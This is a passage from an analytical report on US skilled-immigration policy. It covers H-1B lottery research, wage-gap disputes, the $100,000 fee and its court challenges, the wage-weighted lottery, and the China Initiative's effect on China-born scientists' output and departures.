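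The remaining disagreement between the studies probably reflects whether the visa was a company's first or an extra one. Most companies in the fiscal 2006 and 2007 lotteries had already secured other H-1B workers that year, so losing might mean having four foreign programmers instead of five. Many companies in the April 2007 lottery would have had none if they lost. Mahajan and colleagues found that a visa added a full worker at companies with ten or fewer employees, only 0.2 at those with ten to 100, and nothing measurable at larger ones. But size cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Doran and colleagues found similar displacement at very small companies.

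For patents, the type of company matters most. Petitions that arrived on the last day came from companies that had patented more than earlier applicants, and they were for better-paid and better-educated workers. This casts doubt on Dimmock and colleagues' argument that Doran's sample was biased against finding a benefit because companies that really needed someone would have petitioned before the limit was near. A more convincing argument is that an investor-funded start-up with one specialist post to fill suffers more from a vacancy than an ordinary business does. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* likewise reports that lower win rates hurt the survival of young companies in technology-intensive industries. Doran and colleagues found no gain among companies with earlier patents, but the lottery sample was too small for that test, so they relied on less rigorous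 comparisons.

The lottery distributes a fixed number of visas, so these studies show what happens when a visa goes to one company instead of another, not how the visas affect the country. A worker whom one company turns away may well find a job at another, and a start-up that fails for lack of an engineer may lose its customers to a competitor.

### When the number of visas changes

Changes in the annual H-1B limit come closer to answering the national question. Congress raised the limit in 1999, and it fell sharply in fiscal 2004. Kerr and Lincoln (2010) used these changes to compare cities. H-1B workers are concentrated in a few places, such as San Francisco and New York, so a higher limit should affect those cities most. The study found that patenting in those cities rose when the limit did.

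Cities' reliance on H-1B workers is not random, however, and San Francisco had other reasons to be inventive in 1999. Doran and colleagues made a similar comparison, for the years after 2003, between companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers and those that did not. The visas appeared to raise patenting, but the gain disappeared once the economists accounted for each company's existing trends. They caution that the same may not be true of other studies, but their result is still a reason to treat the city results as an upper estimate.

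Patents may also be the wrong measure. In *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy* (2026), Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues compared industries that were more and less exposed to the H-1B expansion of 1999 to 2003. Incomes rose for Americans and earlier immigrants, mostly in jobs outside science and engineering, and the gains spread to the industries' customers. They found no direct effect on patents and suggest that companies instead became better at their existing work.

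A large multinational can hire someone abroad when it cannot get them a visa, an option a ten-person start-up lacks. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked visa records to data on the foreign operations of American multinationals. After the limit on H-1B visas fell in 2004, companies that depended on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than companies that depended on them less, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Glennon found that the jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada. Technology companies might have expanded in China and India anyway, because both were booming, but Glennon also used lottery results, which the boom cannot explain.

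On average, a multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Take a company that petitioned for 211 engineers in April 2007. At the odds that year, it would have expected to lose about 100 of them:

- If it responded like the average multinational, it would have added about 40 jobs abroad. The other 60 posts did not necessarily go to Americans, because the company could also have left them empty or filled them with foreigners on other visas.
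- If it was among the most international, it would have added about 90 jobs abroad, leaving about ten posts for anyone in the United States.

An engineer hired this way in Shanghai still works for an American company, but pays taxes and trains colleagues in China, and may later found a business there. Glennon's figures are averages over many occupations, though, and they describe how companies responded in the 2000s. American companies may now be less willing to put sensitive work in China, in which case more of the jobs would go to India and Canada.

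### Pay, outsourcing and duplicate entries

Critics' best evidence against the programme concerns pay. Employers must offer at least the going wage, but the Department of Labor sets several wage levels for each occupation and area. *Trump creates $100K entry fee for H-1B visas*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the trade unions, argues that these levels are so low that most H-1B workers earn less than the local average for their occupation. That alone does not prove underpayment, because H-1B workers are mostly young, and young workers usually earn less than average.

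Borjas, a Harvard economist who served on President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers in 2025, compared the wage offers in lottery winners' petitions from fiscal 2021 to 2024 with the earnings of Americans of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. He found that the H-1B workers earned about 15% less. The comparable Americans earned more than $125,000 a year, so an employer would save over $100,000 during a six-year visa. Borjas suggests that H-1B workers have little bargaining power, since only 9.4% of them changed employer in a year, compared with 20% to 25% of other highly educated workers. But Dimmock and colleagues cite a study that found similar mobility among H-1B and American workers. The same study also found that foreigners changed jobs more often once they had a green card.

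Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, challenged an earlier version of the study, which had put the gap at 16%. They objected mainly that it compared wages from different years during high inflation, and that it located H-1B workers by the district where they worked but Americans by the district where they lived. When they corrected for both and compared workers within each state, they estimated a gap of 5.1%. After talking with Borjas, Ozimek added a note acknowledging that the study did adjust for inflation, but said the adjustment could not be reproduced.

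In *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, Borjas compared workers by metropolitan area, used a private-sector comparison group, explained the inflation adjustment and still found a wage gap of 15.5%. Accounting for H-1B workers being new to their jobs reduced it to about 12.6%. Borjas concedes that other ways of adjusting for inflation can halve the estimate and that one government survey shows no gap, but argues that this survey misses much of Americans' pay. Using metropolitan areas answers the objection about location, and Borjas also seems right to value a salary at the time the worker receives it. But because the estimate depends so much on the price index dates and the survey used, a gap anywhere from 5% to 15% is credible.

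The pay gap also varies by age. He and Ozimek found that H-1B workers aged 22 and 23 earned over 20% more than Americans of the same age, and that H-1B workers earned less only from about age 34. Two thirds of lottery winners were 33 or younger, and most of those had come from American student visas. Comparing people within states probably overstates H-1B workers' relative pay, because they cluster in expensive cities, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse the result for the youngest. A graduate like Lin is therefore unlikely to be cheap labour. Older winners more often came straight from abroad to work for large outsourcing companies, and the case that these workers are underpaid is much stronger.

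Outsourcing companies hire programmers and contract them out to clients, who may then lay off their own staff. The Economic Policy Institute says that outsourcers have "hijacked" the lottery by paying the lowest wages the law allows. The lottery favours them because a company that files thousands of petitions for interchangeable programmers can rely on getting its share, while a start-up that wants one particular person may get no visa. *Fix the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), from the conservative think tank American Compass, proposes giving visas to the highest-paid jobs and making clients liable when contractors displace American workers. The liability rule targets outsourcing and would have little effect on an AI company that employs its own researchers.

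Some companies also manipulated the odds. In 2020 USCIS replaced full petitions with a short online registration that cost $10, and each registration was a separate entry in the lottery. An employer could register a person only once, but several employers could register the same person. When each registration had a 25% chance, a worker with three had a 58% chance of being selected. Some workers with multiple registrations had several real job offers. Others relied on small firms that broke the rules by coordinating their registrations to improve the workers' chances.

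USCIS counted about 759,000 eligible registrations for fiscal 2024, of which about 409,000 were for people with more than one. The following year the agency began drawing people instead of registrations, so extra registrations no longer helped. Multiple registrations fell to about 47,000, and to fewer than 8,000 the year after. The main lottery studies use earlier draws, so this abuse hardly affects their results. But it reduced honest applicants' chances for several years, so Lin's classmates who lost in 2023 had a real grievance.

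### From programmers to leading AI researchers

The lottery studies provide little direct evidence about the people who lead AI research in the United States, who probably number a few hundred. Most of the visas studied went to programmers and analysts. The start-ups in Dimmock's sample offered an average salary of $85,100, a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher earns. Even if 50 leading researchers had entered one lottery, their later results would vary too much for a comparison of winners and losers to measure the visa's effect. Patents would also be a poor measure of their work, because AI companies publish some of their best ideas and keep others secret.

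The finding that visas matter most for well-paid hires at young companies suggests that losing a leading researcher would hurt a small AI company far more than the average estimate implies. How much more is unknown, because the evidence doesn't extend beyond ordinary engineering salaries. Doran's result on displacement is the least likely to apply to such a loss, because it depends on the company finding a similar worker nearby.

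Leading researchers also need the lottery less. They can often get an O-1 visa or file for a green card themselves, and a large company can usually arrange one of these, or a job in London or Toronto, for someone it badly wants to keep. Glennon's estimate for the most international companies is probably the best guide to what happens when a company cannot get a visa for a researcher. It implies that the company keeps the researcher, but in another country.

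The lottery matters more a few years earlier in a career, before anyone knows who the leading researchers will be. A new graduate seldom has the publication record that an O-1 requires. At odds of one in four, a graduate who enters the lottery three times during OPT has a 42% chance of losing every time, though an American master's degree or doctorate improves the odds somewhat. If talented graduates lose as often as ordinary ones, the lottery sends away some future leaders of the field. This hurts small companies most, because they have no foreign office where these graduates could work.

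## The $100,000 H-1B fee and the weighted lottery, 2025–2026

Until September 2025, the government charged a few thousand dollars for a new H-1B visa, and a lottery with equal odds decided which companies got one. Since then the Trump administration has tried twice to charge employers more than $100,000 per visa, first by presidential order and then by regulation. Courts have blocked the first fee, and the second is still a proposal. The administration has also weighted the lottery towards better-paid jobs, and that change is in force.

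### A payment as a condition of entry

On Friday 19 September 2025 President Trump signed Proclamation 10973, which barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers had paid $100,000. It took effect that Sunday for one year. Banks and technology companies were alarmed until USCIS explained on Saturday that the fee did not affect people who already held visas. In October the agency limited the fee to workers outside the United States and workers already in the country whom it judged ineligible to switch to an H-1B without leaving. Employers could ask for an exception in the national interest, but USCIS said these would be "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of federal immigration measures.

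USCIS normally sets visa fees by regulation, to cover its costs. The proclamation relied on the president's power to suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival would harm the country, or to put "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate" on it. *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation* (Jacobs, 2025), written for the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, notes that the Supreme Court read this power broadly in 2018 when it upheld a ban on travellers from several countries. That case did not involve a payment.

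The courts therefore had to decide whether the power to bar people from entering the country includes the power to charge for their entry. On 23 December 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that it does, and rejected the suit by the US Chamber of Commerce and the leading research universities. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin, in Boston, ruled for 20 states that had also sued. He held that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorised, and that the agencies had skipped the public notice and comment required for a new rule.

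Sorokin put his ruling on hold while the government asked the appeals court to intervene, which brought the fee back for a few weeks, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. On 24 July the First Circuit Court of Appeals refused to halt the ruling. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reports that the three judges, all appointed by Democratic presidents, concluded that the government had not shown it was likely to win. According to the law firm Adams and Reese, they reasoned that Congress must clearly delegate any power to impose a financial burden, and that the entry laws don't mention one.

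President Trump renewed the proclamation for a second year on 18 September 2026. Twelve days later, in a case brought by a nurse-recruitment company, trade unions and others, a federal judge in California ordered a preliminary halt because the government had not followed rulemaking procedure. AIP reports that the order leaves both proclamations standing but effectively unenforceable, and that DHS has suspended the fee. The government is appealing against the Boston ruling, and the Chamber against the Washington one. NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* warns that the two appeals courts could disagree, in which case the Supreme Court would probably have to decide.

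### A fee as cost recovery

On 25 August 2026, before the renewal, the administration published a plan that does not rely on the president's power to restrict entry. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every cap-subject petition, on top of all other fees. The amount is roughly what DHS wants to recover divided by the number of visas, and USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* estimates revenue of about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions. Workers already in the United States would no longer be exempt, but universities and non-profit or government research bodies would not have to pay.

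The legal basis is a law that lets the government set immigration fees to recover the full cost of "adjudication and naturalization services", including similar services provided free to asylum seekers and others. Employers have long paid part of the cost of asylum cases through these fees. But 64% of the new money would leave USCIS. The immigration courts, which decide deportation cases, would get $2.96 billion, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) would get $1.05 billion. The Institute for Progress objects that the law treats inspection and detention as separate services with their own accounts, and that Congress already funds these agencies. DHS concedes that it has never before set a fee to cover costs that Congress generally pays. In 2019 it proposed sending USCIS fees to ICE, but a court blocked the resulting rule because an improperly appointed acting secretary had issued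 it. The court did not decide whether ICE could receive the fees.

DHS has published a proposal and invited comments, which deals with the procedural defect that Sorokin found. The larger problem remains, because it is hard to describe a fee that pays for deportation courts as the cost of handling an employer's petition. If a judge allowed only USCIS's share, the fee would be about $37,000, still roughly ten times the $3,595 that most companies with more than 25 employees pay now.

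### How the weighted lottery works

DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners*, published on 29 December 2025, weights the H-1B lottery by wage level. The Department of Labor sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area. A worker whose salary offer reaches Level IV, the highest, now gets four entries in the lottery, while a worker at Level III gets three, Level II two and Level I one.

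Suppose four people, one at each wage level, compete for a single visa. There are ten entries, so the person at Level I has a 10% chance and the person at Level IV has a 40% chance. Each would have had a 25% chance in the old lottery.

With many visas, the advantage of extra entries is smaller because nobody can win twice. DHS ignores this in its published odds, treating four entries as four times the chance of one. The last column shows better odds, calculated from the number of petitions DHS expects at each level.

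| Wage level | Share of past petitions (%) | Old chance (%) | DHS's published chance (%) | Chance implied by expected petitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 28 | 30 | 15 | 17 |
| II | 55 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| III | 12 | 30 | 46 | 43 |
| IV | 5 | 30 | 61 | 53 |

Even these odds are probably too high. DHS took the wage levels from the certificates that employers file, and many employers pay more than the certificate requires. *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, used the salaries on offer instead and found that 18% of randomly drawn winners were at Level IV. Each person at Level IV gets four entries, so a larger share at that level lowers everyone's odds.

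New graduates do badly because the wage levels compare pay within the same occupation and area, and pay rises with experience. A machine-learning graduate offered $150,000 in San Francisco could be at Level I, while a programmer with ten years' experience on $120,000 in a cheaper city is at Level III. Among past petitions, 36% of those for people with a master's degree or higher were at Level I, compared with 20% of the rest. At the odds in the last column, people with a master's or higher would have an average chance of 28% and the others 31%, before the separate draw for 20,000 holders of advanced American degrees.

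A graduate who stayed at Level I for all three attempts would lose every lottery 57% of the time, up from 35% under the old system. A pay rise to Level II after the first attempt would cut this to 39%. Employers can therefore improve a graduate's odds by raising pay, which is easy for a leading AI company but harder for a start-up that offers shares in place of part of the salary. Doctoral graduates are less exposed than others, and the Penn Wharton group expects the fee and the weighting together to raise their share of winners from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%.

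The Department of Labor has also proposed raising the pay required for each wage level. On the proposed scale, 7.2% of randomly drawn winners would be at Level IV, instead of 18%, and some graduates' offers would fall below the minimum for entering the lottery.

### Three hires under the two fees

The two fees affect very different people. The figures below leave out the ordinary filing charges.

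| Hire | Fee under the 2025 proclamation | Fee under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, a new doctoral graduate in America, joins a chip start-up | none | $103,265 |
| A large company brings in an engineer from Bangalore | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| A university brings in a researcher from Zurich on an H-1B | $100,000 | none |

Under the proclamation, the start-up could have hired Lin without paying the fee, as long as she stayed in the country until USCIS approved her change of status. Under the proposal, it would owe $103,265, but only after she won the lottery, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026). The proposed OPT charges would come earlier and add $100,000, bringing the total for Lin to $203,265 if the start-up reimbursed her university.

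If Lin won in her first year, the total would be $173,265, because she wouldn't need the second OPT period, which accounts for $30,000. If she stayed at Level II, she would have about a one in three chance of losing three times. In that case, the university and the start-up would have spent $100,000 and she would still have to leave.

The start-up would also risk paying the $103,265 and soon losing Lin to a rival, a risk that a larger company would not carry. Once a worker has been counted against the annual limit, a new employer's petition is normally no longer subject to it, so a rival could hire Lin a year later without paying the fee. Spread over a six-year visa, the fee is about $17,200 a year, or 14% of the average new H-1B salary that the Institute for Progress assumes. If Lin left after one year, the fee would equal 85% of that salary.

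For the engineer in Bangalore, the two fees are almost the same, but DHS's proposed fee would be charged on top of any others. If the government won its appeals and finalized the rule, the company would owe $203,265 for this engineer too. A large company could instead employ the engineer in India, or do so for a year and then apply for an L-1, a visa for transferring a company's own managers and specialists. Neither fee applies to the L-1.

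The university owes nothing at present, and would face the $100,000 again only if the courts revived the proclamation.

The Penn Wharton group estimates that the proclamation's fee applied to 71% of registrations for Indian citizens but only 16% of those for Chinese citizens, most of whom were probably already in the country as students. The proposed fee would apply to all of these registrations, so it would matter to Chinese graduates of American universities, whom the proclamation has affected little.

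### How employers responded

Only 85 employers had paid the fee by 15 February 2026, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. DHS found that new petitions for workers abroad fell by 91.2% while the fee was in effect. The Institute for Progress, which quotes the DHS analysis, reports that the decline grew from 81% in the first full month to more than 97% in the last.

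The fee was clearly the main cause of this fall, because the drop was in exactly the petitions it covered. But the size of the fall may partly reflect employers waiting, since the proclamation was due to expire after a year and was challenged in court within two weeks. DHS calls the decline a short-term shock. The Institute for Progress replies that a shock would have faded, while this decline grew. That rules out simple panic but not waiting, because employers had more reason to hold off as a court ruling and the expiry date approached.

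The Penn Wharton model estimates that employers would pay the $100,000 fee for 30% to 56% of workers abroad, which implies a fall of 44% to 70%. The rest of the 91% fall may roughly reflect postponed hiring, although the model may also overstate what employers will pay. Petition counts from autumn 2026, when the fee was suspended, will be a better test because postponed petitions should reappear.

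Despite the fee, employers filed enough petitions to fill the 85,000 places for fiscal 2027, and Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that USCIS needed no second round of selection. This is weak evidence about the new proposal, because most of those who filled the places could switch status inside the United States without paying the fee.

WR Immigration's *H-1B Cap Reached* reports that 71.5% of lottery winners had advanced American degrees, up from 57% the year before, and that 17.7% were at wage Level I. The Level I share is close to DHS's forecast that the weighting would reduce it from its past 28% to 16%. The weighting does not explain the rise in advanced degrees, because it slightly reduces the odds of people who hold them. The most likely cause is the fee, which kept out many workers from abroad. According to the Penn Wharton group, only 11.5% of those workers have a master's degree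 or higher, compared with 63.8% of the people the fee exempted.

New graduates as a group therefore did better in 2026 than they would have under the weighted lottery alone, because the fee removed much of their competition. If the fee is still suspended in March 2027, those competitors can return while the weighting remains, which could make that lottery much harder for Lin's classmates.

Adams and Reese also say that raising the registration charge from $10 to $215 and drawing people instead of entries discouraged registrations. Both changes were already in place for the 2025 lottery, so they help to explain why registrations are far below their 2023 peak, but not why the largest employers that recruit abroad registered 80% to 100% fewer workers in 2026 than in 2025.

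Other reactions stem more from uncertainty than from the fee. A Bloomberg report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project links H-1B restrictions to a falling Indian population in the Dallas suburbs. House prices in Collin County, where many H-1B workers had settled, dropped 9% in a year, compared with 4% across the metropolitan area. The $100,000 fee never applied to workers already living there. Fewer newcomers may explain some of the fall, but fear of losing a job or failing to renew a visa may explain more.

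Canada's 2025 federal budget announced plans for a faster immigration route for H-1B holders, according to the National Immigration Forum. Since people who already hold the visa are exempt from both fees, the offer should appeal most to Indians facing a decade or more in the green-card queue, particularly if DHS abolishes the 60 days they have to find a new job after a layoff. The announcement is not evidence that anyone has moved.

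Petition counts don't show what happened to the workers whom nobody sponsored. Some probably took jobs in the same companies' foreign offices, as happened after Congress let the visa limit fall in 2004. The US Chamber warned of this within a week of the proclamation. Others may have applied for an O-1, which carries neither fee. The $100,000 fee gives employers good reason to pay lawyers to try for one, but only people with a strong record qualify. Most of the workers the proclamation covered were programmers with a bachelor's degree, so the O-1 can have replaced only a small part of the missing petitions, though it could have replaced most of those for leading AI researchers.

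### The arguments over the price

The administration argues that employers use the H-1B to save money. Jacobs argues that the law lets them pay foreigners less than Americans and hire without first looking for an American, and that a high fee would leave only the employers who really need the worker. The government's lawyers can point to the pay gap that Borjas estimated. The simulation behind the proposal also comes from Borjas. In it, an employer pays the fee if six years of wage savings exceed it.

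That simulation shows a weakness in using the fee as a screen, because the employers that underpay their workers the most save the most and can best afford the fee. When the Penn Wharton group assumed that employers weigh these savings against the fee, the fee lowered the average pay of lottery winners by about $3,600. When it assumed no savings on wages, the fee raised average pay by about $7,600. The weighted lottery on its own raised it by about $11,200. If the aim is to move visas towards better-paid workers, the weighting achieves most of that, and the fee may reverse some of the gain.

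Bier (2026), in *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H‑1B Visas*, from the Cato Institute, calls the proposal a tax on the right to file a petition. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) says that DHS's calculation "contradicts itself", because DHS counts on employers paying the fee while praising it for leading fewer of them to sponsor workers.

The fee could deter many employers and still raise the full $8.8 billion, because demand for H-1Bs is far above the limit. The Institute for Progress estimates that demand could fall by 65% before any visa went unused. But if every visa were still used, American workers would gain little, since companies would hire as many foreigners as before.

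Whether demand would fall by more than 65% depends largely on how underpaid H-1B workers are. The Institute for Progress collected five estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Fall in demand (%) | Visas left unused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Borjas's simulation, with H-1B workers paid 16% less than Americans | 63 | 0 |
| The same simulation, with He and Ozimek's gap of 5% | about 70 | 13 |
| The same simulation, with economist Michael Clemens's finding that H-1B workers earn 6% more | 78 | 38 |
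| The institute's survey of employers | 77.5 | 36 |
| Employers' response to the 2025 fee | 91 | 75 |

The first three estimates share a model, so they are not fully independent. The employers in the survey had an interest in predicting large cuts, and the response to the 2025 fee includes employers who were waiting for it to end. The institute also used the last row to estimate that the government would lose $59 billion over ten years, mostly in taxes from workers who never came, so that figure is close to a worst case. A shortfall of 10% to 40% of the visas is more plausible.

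DHS assumes there would be no shortfall, which can be true only if H-1B workers are substantially underpaid. If they earn about as much as Americans, as some of Borjas's critics believe, there is less abuse to deter and the fee would drive away many more workers.

The two sides disagree less about whether to charge than about how much. The Institute for Progress accepts that when demand exceeds the limit, a higher price could direct visas to the workers employers value most. It suggests setting the price by auction. USCIS would open registration at $103,265 and require binding commitments to pay. If too few employers registered, it would lower the price and reopen registration until it had enough commitments to fill the 85,000 places. Everyone would pay the final price. The institute thinks Congress would have to change the law to allow this. An auction would also favour employers with cash,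 whereas the lottery studies found that visas bring the largest benefits to young companies, which have little of it.

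## The China Initiative and the departure of China-born scientists

Many China-born scientists in the United States have a green card or American citizenship, so visa rules and fees no longer affect them. But between 2018 and 2022 they faced the risk that prosecutors would treat their links with China as a crime. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to stop the theft of American technology. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) quotes Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, as saying the threat extended to "universities and research institutions".

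### From spying to paperwork

Some of the cases involved espionage. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from an American manufacturer. Investigations at universities mostly found incomplete forms rather than spying.

Scientists who apply for federal grants must list their other posts and funding. The funding agency uses the list to check that nobody else is paying for the same work, that the applicant has time to do it, and that no other institution has a claim on the results. A scientist who left out a Chinese professorship could face charges of fraud or false statements. These charges looked easier to prove than economic espionage, which requires evidence that someone took a trade secret and meant to benefit a foreign government.

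By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Disclosure was the main issue in none of the 2018 cases but in about half of the new cases in 2020. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of all defendants. The conviction rate understates prosecutors' success because many defendants lived in China and never came to court, and other cases were still open.

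*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academics came under open investigation and two dozen faced criminal charges. Few of these prosecutions reached a jury. More often, prosecutors dropped the charges or the scientist pleaded guilty, contrary to the claim in Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* that most ended in not-guilty verdicts or hung juries.

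The FBI suspected Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, of working for a Chinese recruitment programme, and agents followed him for nearly two years without finding any espionage. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him instead with fraud and false statements, saying he had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology while he held grants from NASA, which Congress bars from funding joint work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count, finding no evidence that he had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had dismissed him and later took him back.

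In January 2021 the FBI arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and an American citizen. Prosecutors said he had failed to tell the Department of Energy about his Chinese posts. They also cited $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT replied that the Shenzhen money was for a collaboration with the institute, not for Chen. Energy Department officials later told prosecutors that the grant application had not required the disclosures, and in January 2022 the government dropped all charges before trial. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

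A month later the Justice Department ended the programme, citing "perceptions" that it had unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal. It continued to investigate Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that also covers other hostile governments.

### The NIH investigations and the case for enforcement

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended many more careers than the courts did. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency then sent them questions about particular scientists. The universities had to investigate because they, not the scientists, formally hold the grants. By July 2021 at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions had come under investigation, and about 90% of the cases involved China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts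 and colleagues, 2024). The journal *Science* later counted more than 100 who had lost their jobs.

Some of the concealment was real and serious. Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying to obtain about $4 million in NIH grants while hiding work for China, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about a Chinese recruitment contract worth up to $50,000 a month. An agency can't judge whether a scientist's obligations conflict if it doesn't know about them, which is a good argument for enforcing disclosure.

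The dismissals are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the convictions. Universities seldom want to lose people who win grants, which suggests that many of those dismissed had broken the rules. But universities also depended on NIH for much of their other income and had reason to satisfy it quickly. The agency issued a detailed reminder of what to disclose only in 2019, after the investigations had begun. Monica Bertagnolli, who later directed NIH, acknowledged that its actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. The evidence that secrets were transferred through the hidden ties is even weaker. Thorp, who edited the Science journals, found little or no sign that trade secrets had reached China early.

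### What happened to scientists' output

Few scientists came under investigation, but many more worked with colleagues in China. Jia and colleagues identified 35,140 senior American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published with scientists in other foreign countries but not in China. If the investigations did damage, the first group should have fallen behind the second after 2018.

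From 2019 to 2021, the China group published about 1% fewer papers than the comparison predicted, but its work received about 10% fewer citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Scientists in China may be more likely to cite people they know, so an American who stopped working with them could lose citations without doing worse research.

The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, which supports the claim that political tension caused it. But most of the period overlaps with the pandemic, when China's border stayed closed for longer than most, so American scientists would have found Chinese partners harder to visit than European ones. The losses were larger in fields that depended heavily on Chinese co-authors than in fields that depended heavily on NIH money, which suggests a general break with China as much as a reaction to the NIH's letters.

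Scientists known to be under investigation made up less than 1% of the China group, even if all of them were in it, so most of the effect must have come from scientists' caution. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Several had relied on laboratories and equipment in China, or had recruited students through their partners there. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory.

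### Counting departures from addresses on papers

No American agency records which scientists emigrate. Xie and colleagues inferred it from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers that lists their authors' institutions. They selected authors who had one of 832 common Chinese surnames and whose first paper gave an American address. They counted scientists as having left for China when their papers began to give a Chinese address and no longer gave an American one.

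If Lin, the doctoral student, publishes her first paper from her American university, takes a professorship in Shanghai in 2040, and gives only the Shanghai address on her papers from 2041 onwards, the method records her departure in 2041. It would miss a postdoctoral researcher who had published in Hangzhou before coming to America, and anyone who returned to China to work for a company and stopped publishing. It would count an American-born scientist called Wang who moved to Beijing.

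The study's yearly counts of moves to China are below. The total includes a small number of social scientists.

| Year | Engineering and computing | Mathematics and physical science | Life science | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 110 | 279 | 294 | 715 |
| 2016 | 168 | 319 | 348 | 875 |
| 2017 | 175 | 341 | 348 | 914 |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 1,062 |
| 2019 | 202 | 468 | 430 | 1,173 |
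| 2020 | 244 | 495 | 423 | 1,215 |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 1,490 |

The departure totals give little support to Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the trend accelerated after 2018. Departures rose by 49% in the three years before the programme could have had much effect, and by 40% in the three years after. If they had kept rising by the same number each year as between 2015 and 2018, 3,880 scientists would have left from 2019 to 2021. The study counted 3,878. If the trend is measured from 2010 instead, departures over those three years exceeded the projection by about 170, or less than 5%.

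The final version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, counted moves to every country. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, totalled 19,955 over the whole period, and increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. If the 75% increase refers to 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the total. Steady growth of about 10% a year would give a total of roughly 19,500, and a sharp acceleration after 2018 would give a lower one, but the reported total is higher.

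### Other reasons for the rise

Part of the increase in departures reflects growth in the number of Chinese scientists in America. Stay rates account for this growth. Between the last two government surveys, the five-year stay rate for Chinese doctoral graduates fell by five percentage points, while the ten-year rate rose by four. If the China Initiative had driven out established scientists in large numbers, the ten-year rate should have fallen too.

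The American Conservative, a magazine that opposes admitting more Chinese students, argues that China also had more to offer, and the scientists' destinations support this. Of those who left in 2010, 48% went to mainland China or Hong Kong, rising to 67% in 2021. The number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760, while the number going elsewhere nearly doubled. Fear of American prosecutors would push people towards other countries as well as China, so the difference probably reflects China's growing attraction.

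The pandemic could have raised or lowered the number of departures. Scarce flights and China's entry restrictions made it harder to move back. One scientist told Xie and colleagues that the family would already have left the US for good if not for the travel restrictions and American citizenship. But in early 2020 the US barred foreigners arriving from China, so some researchers who were visiting family there could not return and may have taken jobs in China. If the pandemic delayed many departures, it could have hidden an effect of the prosecutions.

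The method may exaggerate the latest departure figures. Some scientists held posts in both countries, which became risky after 2018. A professor who already worked mostly in Beijing and gave up an American title would look like a new departure. The data also end in December 2021, so someone whose latest paper gave only a Chinese address would count as having left, even if their next paper gave an American one.

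Between 2018 and 2021, moves to China rose by 22% among life scientists and by more than 50% both in engineering and computing and in the physical sciences. If the NIH investigations had driven the total, the life sciences should have seen the larger increase. Within the life sciences, however, returns by experienced researchers increased after 2019 while returns by junior ones slowed, and the investigations targeted people senior enough to hold grants. Jia and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to leave the country than the comparison group. The China Initiative and the NIH investigations probably pushed out some established scientists, but total departures would very likely have risen without them.

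A stronger test would follow Chinese-origin scientists in Britain or Canada over the same years, since they were also affected by China's pull and the pandemic but did not face the American prosecutions.

### How afraid scientists were

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities, nearly all of them in tenured or tenure-track posts. Among them:

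- 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States.
- 61% had thought about moving abroad.
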